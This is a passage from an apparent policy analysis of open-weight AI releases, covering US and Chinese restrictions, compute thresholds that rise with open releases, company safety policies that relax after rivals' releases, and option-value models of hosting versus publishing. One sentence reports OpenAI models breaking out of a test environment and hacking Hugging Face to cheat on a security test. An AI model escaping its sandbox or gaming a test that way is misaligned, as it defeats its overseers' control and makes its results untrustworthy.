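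American companies disagreed about whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Uren cites an Axios source who said that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban on these models every three to five months. The chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned to protect them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people who run their own models need chips. MacCarthy says the campaign is part of the reason the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. He opposes banning such models as a class, but thinks they need the same reviews as closed ones. His position is stronger, because only a review before publication can prevent a release.

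Opponents of a ban gained a good example in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept sensitive data inside the company. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Uren concludes that banning foreign open-weight models outright makes no sense.

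According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), by mid-October the US government had neither added the Chinese model developers to the Entity List nor banned their models from the commercial market. According to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), it then ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry protested on October 21. The ministry also objected to recent US sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets.

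Two proposals in Congress would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying restricted Chinese models and software built on them. An American company that built its product on Kimi could lose its government customers. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese developers and any "derivative models", including ones that someone else has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. This would stop suppliers from evading the ban by renaming a model, but officials would need some way to tell where a model's weights came from. Zhou expects government restrictions to discourage some private companies from using the models too, especially those with government contracts.

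The Commerce Department also tried to slow down future models by issuing a rule on November 16 to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced American chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese developers could not import these chips but had been able to use them in other countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. These are forecasts, and AI companies miss release dates for many reasons. According to an August article in Just Security, controls on chipmaking equipment still cause delays, but no export control can now decide who leads in AI.

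Companies can also slow future open models by making distillation harder. In October Anthropic said it had cut the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract for distillation by 90% to 99%, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. These measures matter less if distillation was never the main reason for Chinese progress. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain how good Kimi K3 is.

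No general US ban on commercial use of Chinese open-weight models appears to have followed by early December.

### Will China stop its companies from publishing?

The Chinese government has more power over future Chinese models than the US does, because it can order the developers not to publish. In July Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) says the limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect.

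On October 16 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. American regulators made a similar exception for published encryption code in 2000.

Under a plan explained by China's commerce ministry, new open-source releases would need a licence, but the government would grant it automatically, almost as soon as the company applied (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The plan would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. A strong general-purpose model may be able to do both, so its treatment would depend largely on how officials apply these categories.

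The plan also defines exports differently from the US order against Anthropic. The ministry does not count a foreigner's use of a restricted Chinese model through an app or an API as an export. It does count installing the model on servers abroad, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. China would therefore control transfers of the weights, which are hard to undo, but not online access, which a provider can cut off later.

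Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way on October 16. The duty began on the day of the announcement, so companies could not avoid it by rushing their exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to state television said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". The public could comment on the plan until November 15, and the government does not appear to have published a final list by early December.

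So far the plan has not made it much harder to publish a model. But it would give officials a record of each release and a licence they could later make harder to get. Webster thinks they would tighten licensing only if the security risks outweighed the benefits, which include foreign customers, investment in Chinese start-ups and a better reputation abroad. He doubts fear of dissidents would be the reason, since the government already watches Chinese cyberspace closely. He thinks officials are more likely to change their minds after a cyber disaster blamed on a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen. Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, so officials may also expect to see any new danger in the US first.

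Companies may stop publishing weights for their own reasons. In 2026 Alibaba offered the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service, probably to attract cloud customers. It resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, and asked outside companies that host them for a share of their revenue.

### Do old open models stop mattering?

Even if nobody can recall a published model, it might become harmless with age. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Defenders can therefore soon use something better than any model an attacker has downloaded, and today's best open model will look weak in two years. Whether the older model is then safe depends on the kind of danger.

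Some dangers last only while attackers are ahead of defenders. Suppose a newly public model can find 100 unknown flaws in a popular program, and defenders with better models fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After a year, 100 × 0.8¹² ≈ 7 flaws are left, and the old model is of little use against an updated copy of the program. Something like this may already be happening. Uren reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that most servers run, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, probably after finding them with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have been giving security teams early access to their strongest models for this work.

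The danger fades more slowly for organisations that do not install the fixes. If a hospital has not updated its software since the model came out, its systems still have all 100 flaws. Attackers also need skill and computing power to turn a flaw into a successful attack, as Webster points out, so how dangerous a model is depends only partly on its age.

Other dangers depend on whether a model is good enough for a task, however good newer models are. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open-weight Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy, who reports this, does not say whether the instructions would have worked. If an open model gives instructions that work, they will work just as well ten years later, because people will not become immune to the virus just because better models are released. Similarly, DeepNude's fake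 nudes were crude by today's standards but realistic enough to humiliate the women in them.

Society can also reduce these dangers in other ways. For example, Özcan and her co-authors recommend that companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests more carefully, so that someone with good instructions still cannot get the materials. Such measures take years to put in place, and a model can spread within a day of its release.

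An old model can also become easier to misuse. If a large model needs $1 million of hardware today and the price falls by 30% a year, the same hardware will cost about $170,000 in five years, which many more people can afford. Better software for running models may also get more out of the old weights than the developer did in testing.

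## How do models already released move the thresholds?

Publishing an open-weight model can immediately loosen the rules for later models. Regulators and companies see little point in restricting something that people can already download, so they tend to restrict only what goes beyond it. Under a US export rule of January 2025, the limit for closed models would have risen whenever a strong enough open model appeared. Some AI companies' safety policies also let them relax safeguards after a rival's release. Thresholds based on training computation become looser even without new open models, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations.

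### A limit that rose with open releases

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the first US export controls on model weights, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model took 10²⁶ or more operations to train. Officials would normally have refused a licence, except for 18 favoured destinations such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The rule would still have let foreigners use the models through an API, which the Commerce Department tried to stop by letter in June 2026.

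The bureau chose 10²⁶ partly because of the models already available. It thought controls on models below that level would be ineffective, because they were stored all over the world and foreign companies also offered them. The threshold therefore marked the level above which officials thought they could still control models, although some models below it already worried them. The bureau wrote that these models had "shown concerning capabilities", and it expected the next generation to be considerably more dangerous.

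The bureau exempted published weights however large the model was. It knew of no open model that had reached 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. It cited small companies that had built some of the best translation apps on open weights.

The rule extended this exemption to closed models that took less computation to train than the best open model, so their developers could export them without a licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. The law firm ArentFox Schiff observed in *The Parting Blow* that this let the threshold "float upwards" with each advance in open models.

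Under the regulation, officials would use a combination of widely used benchmarks to identify the most advanced published model. They would then set the limit at the number of operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The limit would not fall when methods improved.

Suppose somebody publishes an open model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and no published method could match it with fewer. The table shows what happens to four closed models.

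| Operations used to train the closed model | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2.9 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed |

If the open model's developer had wasted computation, and others could match the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations using published methods, the limit would rise only to that figure. The closed model that took 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations would still need a licence.

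The rule's introduction described the exempt closed models as less powerful than the best open one, but the regulation itself based the exemption on the number of operations used in training. The bureau noted that closed developers had secret methods that got more capability out of the same computation. A company with such methods could have used 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model much better than the open one, and exported it freely.

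A separate test covered companies that trained an open model further and kept the result secret. They needed no licence if the extra training took no more than the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25% of the figure officials had calculated for the best open model. (The introduction gives the first limit as 2 × 10²⁵.) In the example, 25% of 3 × 10²⁶ is 7.5 × 10²⁵, so the same open release would have tripled the extra training a company could do without a licence.

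The rule was also meant to count distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data and, unless the other model's weights were public, the operations that trained that model. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on answers that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to generate. If the answers came from a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the total is 3.25 × 10²⁶ and the new model needs a licence. If they came from an open model that took the same number of operations to train, the total is only 2.5 × 10²⁵.

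Any developer in the world could have raised the American limit, without official approval, by openly publishing a strong enough model. Epoch AI estimates, in its count of large models, that the first model above 10²⁶ operations was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* (Jiang) reports that xAI said in August 2025 that it would publish Grok 3's weights within six months, but the company does not appear to have done so. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). If the rule had still been in force, American officials would have had to estimate how much computation a model that good required, and a high enough estimate would have freed some American closed models from the rule's restrictions.

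The bureau wanted to delay the spread of each generation of models until people understood its risks and had developed protections. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. If the limit had kept pace with open models, the controls would have covered a leading closed model for only about that long. Software companies can fix many security flaws in four months, but DNA suppliers would struggle to set up better screening of their orders.

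### Thresholds set above existing models

Lawmakers can spare existing models without writing an exemption by setting the threshold above all of them. California's SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* described as "a bit bigger than any that currently exist". Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* reported that no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the bill's threshold, as of April 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order had also used the 10²⁶ threshold when no model on the market had crossed it.

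A threshold set above existing models is easier to pass into law, because nobody has to give up a model they already use. SB 1047 set its threshold this way, but opponents still claimed that the bill would ban open-source AI. Such a threshold can also be reasonably defended on safety grounds, because people have had time to see what existing models do, whereas a larger one may have abilities nobody has seen before.

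But a threshold chosen this way depends on when lawmakers write the bill. In 2020, the same approach would have put it just above OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 1/300 of SB 1047's threshold. The threshold would have risen about 300-fold in four years, although hospital networks did not become 300 times harder to attack.

### What if a rival releases first?

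Some companies have written a similar adjustment into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and conclude that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

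Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a comparable clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy replaces a single trigger for stopping with a range of more flexible responses the company can choose from.

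Meta's February 2025 framework had a similar effect because of how it defined the "critical" level, at which development should stop. A model reached that level if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic attack. Meta's model could therefore drop out of the category, without being changed, once a rival published a model that enabled the same attack.

These clauses are more careful than the export rule because they require a judgment about whether a rival's release really changed the risk, but the company making that judgment wants to sell its own product. Also, if two companies each promise strict safeguards unless the other releases a dangerous model without them, one careless release can lead both to relax their policies, and neither then has much reason to tighten its own again.

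### Marginal risk and gpt-oss

These policies all rely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what available substitutes allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first describes a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write fraudulent emails. The analyst next establishes how common such emails already are and how well spam filters and other defences stop them, and then asks what an open model adds, how easily the defences could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

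Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too weak to show how much risk open models added for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. People sometimes cite this work as evidence that open models add little risk, but it did not reach that conclusion.

OpenAI applied the idea in August 2025, when it published its gpt-oss models. To imitate a well-equipped attacker, its researchers trained one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as good as possible at biology tasks relevant to weapons, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. Both fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields.

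The researchers then compared their altered model with open-weight models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not advance them substantially.

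The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI had trained gpt-oss specifically for dangerous tasks but tested the other models as published, and they might have matched it with the same training. OpenAI therefore had reasonable evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little. After its release, gpt-oss became one of the substitutes against which other developers could judge their own models.

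### Can many small increases add up to a large one?

If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release may add little while the total keeps growing. Suppose attacks on hospital networks cause an expected $100 million of damage a year. A regulator lets a developer publish a model if it would raise the expected damage by no more than 5% over what existing models allow, and each new model uses the full 5%. After *n* releases, the expected damage in millions of dollars is

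100 × 1.05ⁿ.

| Releases so far | Expected damage a year | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105 million | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | $110 million | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | $116 million | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | $122 million | 5% | 22% |
| 8 | $148 million | 5% | 48% |
| 15 | $208 million | 5% | 108% |

After 15 releases, the damage has more than doubled, although every developer obeyed the rule. At one release every two months, this would take two and a half years. If a developer had asked at the start to release a single model that doubled the damage, the regulator would have refused.

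Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If a test cannot reliably detect an increase smaller than 10%, every developer in the table can truthfully report that it found no significant difference from existing models.

The example assumes that hospitals do nothing to protect themselves. If better defences cut the expected damage by 4% between one release and the next, each round multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008, and after 15 releases the expected damage is about $113 million. So small increases add up to a large one only if defenders fail to keep pace. The objection also applies only where newer models are more dangerous, and a model that is only better at writing poetry does not add to the expected damage.

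Supporters of open models reply that restricting a capability people already have adds little safety. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites Claude Mythos as an example. Anthropic gave the model to only a few organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. R Street concludes that Anthropic had controlled access to one model while the capability spread anyway. Anthropic made a similar argument about substitutes when the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5.

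The Mythos example is weaker than it looks, because finding a flaw is much easier once someone has announced that it exists and roughly where it is. Kimi K3's weaker results in the British and American hacking tests also suggest that open models may be only partial substitutes.

Still, the reply is right that a single late decision prevents little of the damage. In the example, blocking the fifteenth model would prevent about $10 million of damage a year, while the other $98 million of added damage would continue. But the fifteenth model has so many substitutes because regulators had already accepted the same argument 14 times. Stopping after the third release would have held the damage at $116 million and prevented $92 million a year, if every developer obeyed. A country that restrains only its own developers would prevent less, because foreign companies would keep releasing models.

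### Would a fixed baseline help?

Regulators could prevent this drift by comparing every new model with the tools people had on a fixed date. If they allowed a total increase of 20% over the starting level of $100 million, the first three models in the table would pass and the fourth would fail.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2025 could not change that baseline, though it could change the safeguards OpenAI required. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against both this baseline and other open models, which makes its decision to publish easier to defend than if it had compared the model only with other open models.

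A fixed baseline becomes harder to test against over time. Researchers usually measure a model's contribution by giving the model to one group of volunteers and only older tools to another. But search engines now show AI-written answers, and many volunteers have used chatbots for years, so it is difficult to recreate what a novice could do in 2021.

Measuring from the start can also block models for no benefit. Suppose foreign open models have already raised the expected damage to $130 million, and an American developer wants to publish one that would allow only $125 million by itself. The American model exceeds the 20% limit, but blocking it would not protect any hospitals. If a regulator makes all developers share the 20%, companies also have a reason to publish early, before others use it up.

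A regulator could avoid some of these problems by using the two comparisons for different decisions. It could compare a new model with existing substitutes to decide whether blocking that release would help. It could compare the total with the dated baseline to decide when to stop allowing further increases, and when hospitals need money for better defences. Somebody would then at least be responsible for the total.

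### How compute thresholds go out of date

A threshold fixed in operations also becomes looser as training becomes more efficient, even if nobody publishes any weights. Moonshot reports, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, that changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If every year brought the same gain, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take

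- 4 × 10²⁵ after one year,
- 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two years, and
- 6.4 × 10²⁴ after three years.

By then it would fall below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Moonshot's figure describes one company's progress between two models, so the real rate could well be faster or slower.

More efficient training methods would also have let companies freely export more capable models under the January 2025 export rule, because its limit did not fall as methods improved. With the limit at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company using methods 2.5 times as efficient could have freely exported a model that would once have taken more than 7 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

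A fixed compute threshold can miss most of a developer's new models even after almost two years of progress. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train but that future models would be much bigger, as quoted by Willison. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models had also taken less than 10²⁶ operations, and many "considerably less", according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. That count includes training after the first long stage. A reply to the post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have taken more.

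backslashN worries about what this means for international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish advances in training methods, on the theory that only large data centres could exploit them and inspectors would be watching those. If a leading model takes less computation than the inspectors look for, the published methods could help somebody train one unobserved.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because companies keep building bigger data centres. Epoch AI projects from recent trends that around 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold of 10²⁶ can at the same time cover a mediocre model that an inefficient developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and miss a better one trained with 8 × 10²⁵.

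California, New York and Illinois have adopted the number anyway, and a draft federal bill uses it too, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. New York's law originally covered distilled models as well, but amendments in March 2026 removed them to match California's wording. This weakened the law's defence against distillation, which LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) had already named as one of the developments that make thresholds obsolete. California requires officials to reassess its definition annually, but the definition may still not change.

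The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and the AI Act mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission had not committed to an update when Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026. It also has to consider predictability, since a company that starts training a model wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes.

Raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, would put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below it. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but only after examining each one. If the current threshold covers too many models, it seems safer to keep it and quickly release harmless models from the extra duties. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, so the Commission would mainly need enough staff to decide these cases promptly.

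Maldonado prefers a definition that changes as the technology advances. She wants Congress to have a federal testing centre develop one based on dangerous capabilities, and notes that the AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A relative definition keeps the number of regulated models small and suits dangers nobody has identified yet, which are most likely to appear in the newest models. It works badly for known dangers that remain as a model ages, such as help with making a virus, because it would stop covering the model once enough better ones had been released.

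Jakub Pachocki has proposed that companies base common limits partly on pre-training loss. This would deal with efficiency more directly, because a company could not stay under such a limit just by reaching the same result with less computation. An employee of the evaluator METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks loss is a much better basis than computation for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

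As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour. Progress in safety research would then raise the limit, instead of a rival's release. But the promises would be voluntary, and a company that saw a competitor cross the limit early would face the same temptation that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

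## Where should a threshold lie if a release cannot be undone?

A regulator should usually set a lower limit for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the same model, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model that proves dangerous. In the example below, publishing makes sense only if the chance that the model is dangerous is under about 2%, while hosting makes sense up to about 16%. Both figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

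### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out this argument for land use. Suppose a government could flood a wild valley to make a reservoir, but does not know how much people will value the wilderness in twenty years. It can still build the dam later if it waits, but it cannot get the valley back once it builds. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the chance to decide later has value, so a dam with a slightly positive expected return may not be worth building yet. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

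Economists call this benefit option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea about risk aversion. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Even a government that cares only about the average result gains by waiting if it might learn something that would change its decision.

The argument is strongest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights. If a government can choose how much of the valley to develop, the prospect of learning more does not always favour developing less at first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does so in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

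### A two-period example

Suppose a new AI model gives its users $10 million of benefits in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, it also causes $100 million of damage in each period that people can use it. Nobody knows beforehand whether it is dangerous, but everybody finds out at the end of the first period. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous.

If the only choices are to release the model for good or never, releasing it is worth, in millions of dollars,

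2 × (10 − 100p) = 20 − 200p.

This is positive if *p* is below 10%.

Now suppose the developer can also host the model during the first period. That costs users $2 million, because some of them need a copy on their own computers. The first period is then worth 10 − 2 − 100p. At the end of it, the developer withdraws a dangerous model and publishes a safe one, so the second period is worth 10 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. The total is

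(8 − 100p) + 10(1 − p) = 18 − 110p,

which is positive if *p* is below 18/110, or 16.4%.

Publishing immediately is better than hosting if

20 − 200p > 18 − 110p, or p < 2/90 = 2.2%.

The 90 in this fraction is the $90 million the developer saves by withdrawing a dangerous model in the second period, which avoids $100 million of damage but deprives users of $10 million of benefits.

| Chance of danger | Value of publishing now | Value of hosting first | Best choice |
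|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18.0 million | $16.9 million | Publish |
| 5% | $10.0 million | $12.5 million | Host |
| 10% | $0 | $7.0 million | Host |
| 15% | −$10.0 million | $1.5 million | Host |
| 20% | −$20.0 million | −$4.0 million | Do not release |

The option to host therefore lowers the limit for publishing a model from a 10% chance of danger to 2.2%, because a fairly cheap trial can now reveal the danger while the developer still controls the model. It also lets people use models with a chance of danger between 10% and 16.4%, which a regulator without that option would have kept off the market.

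### How far the assumptions move the limits

The example assumes that benefits stay the same in both periods, that withdrawal works, that the trial reveals every dangerous model, and that people have no substitutes. The table changes one thing at a time, except in the row where substitutes affect both harm and benefit.

| Assumption | Publish below | Host up to |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.2% | 16.4% |
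| The benefit halves in the second period | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Hosting costs $5 million instead of $2 million | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Withdrawal fails half the time | 5.0% | 11.3% |
| The trial reveals only half of dangerous models | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| Nine later periods instead of one | 0.2% | 51.6% |
| 80% of the loss would occur anyway | 20% | 60% |
| Substitutes also supply 80% of the benefit | 10% | Never |

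Withdrawal can fail because thieves have copied the weights, or because users have already obtained what they need to cause harm. As withdrawal becomes less reliable, hosting loses its advantage over publishing. If withdrawal never worked, hosting would only add a cost, and the limit for publishing would return to 10%.

A longer future has the opposite effect. With nine later periods, a dangerous published model would cause a net loss of $810 million after the trial, so publishing immediately is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 2/810. Hosting looks attractive even at a 50% chance of danger because a single period reveals so much, but this reasoning accepts the first $100 million of damage in exchange for information. If the damage were a pandemic, no regulator should accept a 50% chance of it to learn whether the model is dangerous.

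Substitutes raise the limits most. If 80% of the damage would occur anyway, releasing the model adds only $20 million of damage a period, and under the marginal risk argument, only that added damage counts. Publishing is then worth 20 − 40p and hosting is worth 18 − 30p, so publishing is better when p is below 20%.

But people who can get the same dangerous help from another model can usually get much of the same useful help too. If substitutes also supply 80% of the benefit, this model adds only $2 million a period. Publishing is then worthwhile up to a limit of 10%, and hosting is never the best choice because it costs too much relative to the small benefit that remains. An analyst who accounts for substitutes when estimating the harm but not the benefit will set the limit for publishing twice as high as it should be.

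### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who would find substitutes for a withheld model first, and considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy it through its answers or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, including hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software, often cannot pay for alternatives.

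Commey compares four release policies:

- controlled access, usually through hosting;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication;
- immediate publication with safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

Sophisticated adversaries can remove a model's safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunistic attackers and hinder some legitimate work.

If a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year, the chance that a member still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so publishing would help a larger share of defenders. It would also help nearly all opportunistic attackers,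 who rarely look for substitutes.

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less a developer achieves by withholding the model. In a simplified version, Commey finds the rate at which publishing becomes better than controlled access:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

Here *ρ* is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. The ratio *θ* is the advantage of controlled access if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by all the harm they would do if they had the model from the start.

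With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and a *θ* of 0.6, the break-even rate is 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.525 a year, so publishing is better if adversaries would find a substitute within 1.9 years on average. If *θ* is 0.9, the limit is about four months. If *θ* is 1 or more, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute, because opportunistic misuse or lasting losses outweigh everything else. If *θ* is zero or less, publishing is always better.

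Commey then ran a fuller version with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including misuse, benefits and the lasting cost of publication.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then publication | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the range of each input for illustration, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings when the ranges are narrower and in 32.3% when they are wider, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded publication. A reader could get support for either policy by choosing suitable ranges.

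The results are more useful for deciding what to measure. Controlled access is the best option in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The adversaries' speed matters less: controlled access is best in 25.3% of settings when they are slowest and 12.9% when they are fastest. Estimating how many amateurs would misuse a model may therefore be more important than establishing whether foreign governments already have a similar one.

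Commey's model omits the main point of the two-period example, which is that a developer could discover during a trial that an AI system is dangerous and cancel its publication. In Commey's model, the developer commits to a policy at the start, and irreversibility is a fixed penalty for publishing. Adding the chance to cancel would favour the policies that keep the weights private at first.

### Wait for evidence, or learn from use?

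Waiting has option value only if people learn in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume they do. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt it first and the others later.

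In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The faster-growing technology deserves more caution because the damage grows with its power, while the loss from a short delay is small compared with the technology's long-run benefits.

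Most of the inputs are guesses, so the 40-year figure is not a recommendation for AI. The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed no matter how few of them use the technology. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about land.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that some harms appear only when people use a technology. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but not whether students would lose motivation or eventually learn more from personal tutoring. If regulators learn about harms only from use, they learn nothing by delaying it.

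Gans's model also has two periods, and wider use makes a hidden danger more likely to come to light. If regulators can reverse adoption, they should allow full use as long as

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b > 0, or p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where *b* is the benefit per period, *d* the damage and *δ* the weight on the second period. With the earlier figures of 10 and 100 and equal weight on both periods, the limit is 20/110, or 18.2%. This is the hosting limit from the earlier example without the $2 million cost of hosting.

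When adoption is irreversible, the same figures justify full use only if the chance of danger is at most 5.3%. At a 10% chance, the best choice is to let the technology reach half of its possible users, which reveals something about the danger while limiting the permanent damage. A company can do this with a hosted model by admitting customers gradually, but it cannot restrict published weights to a fraction of users.

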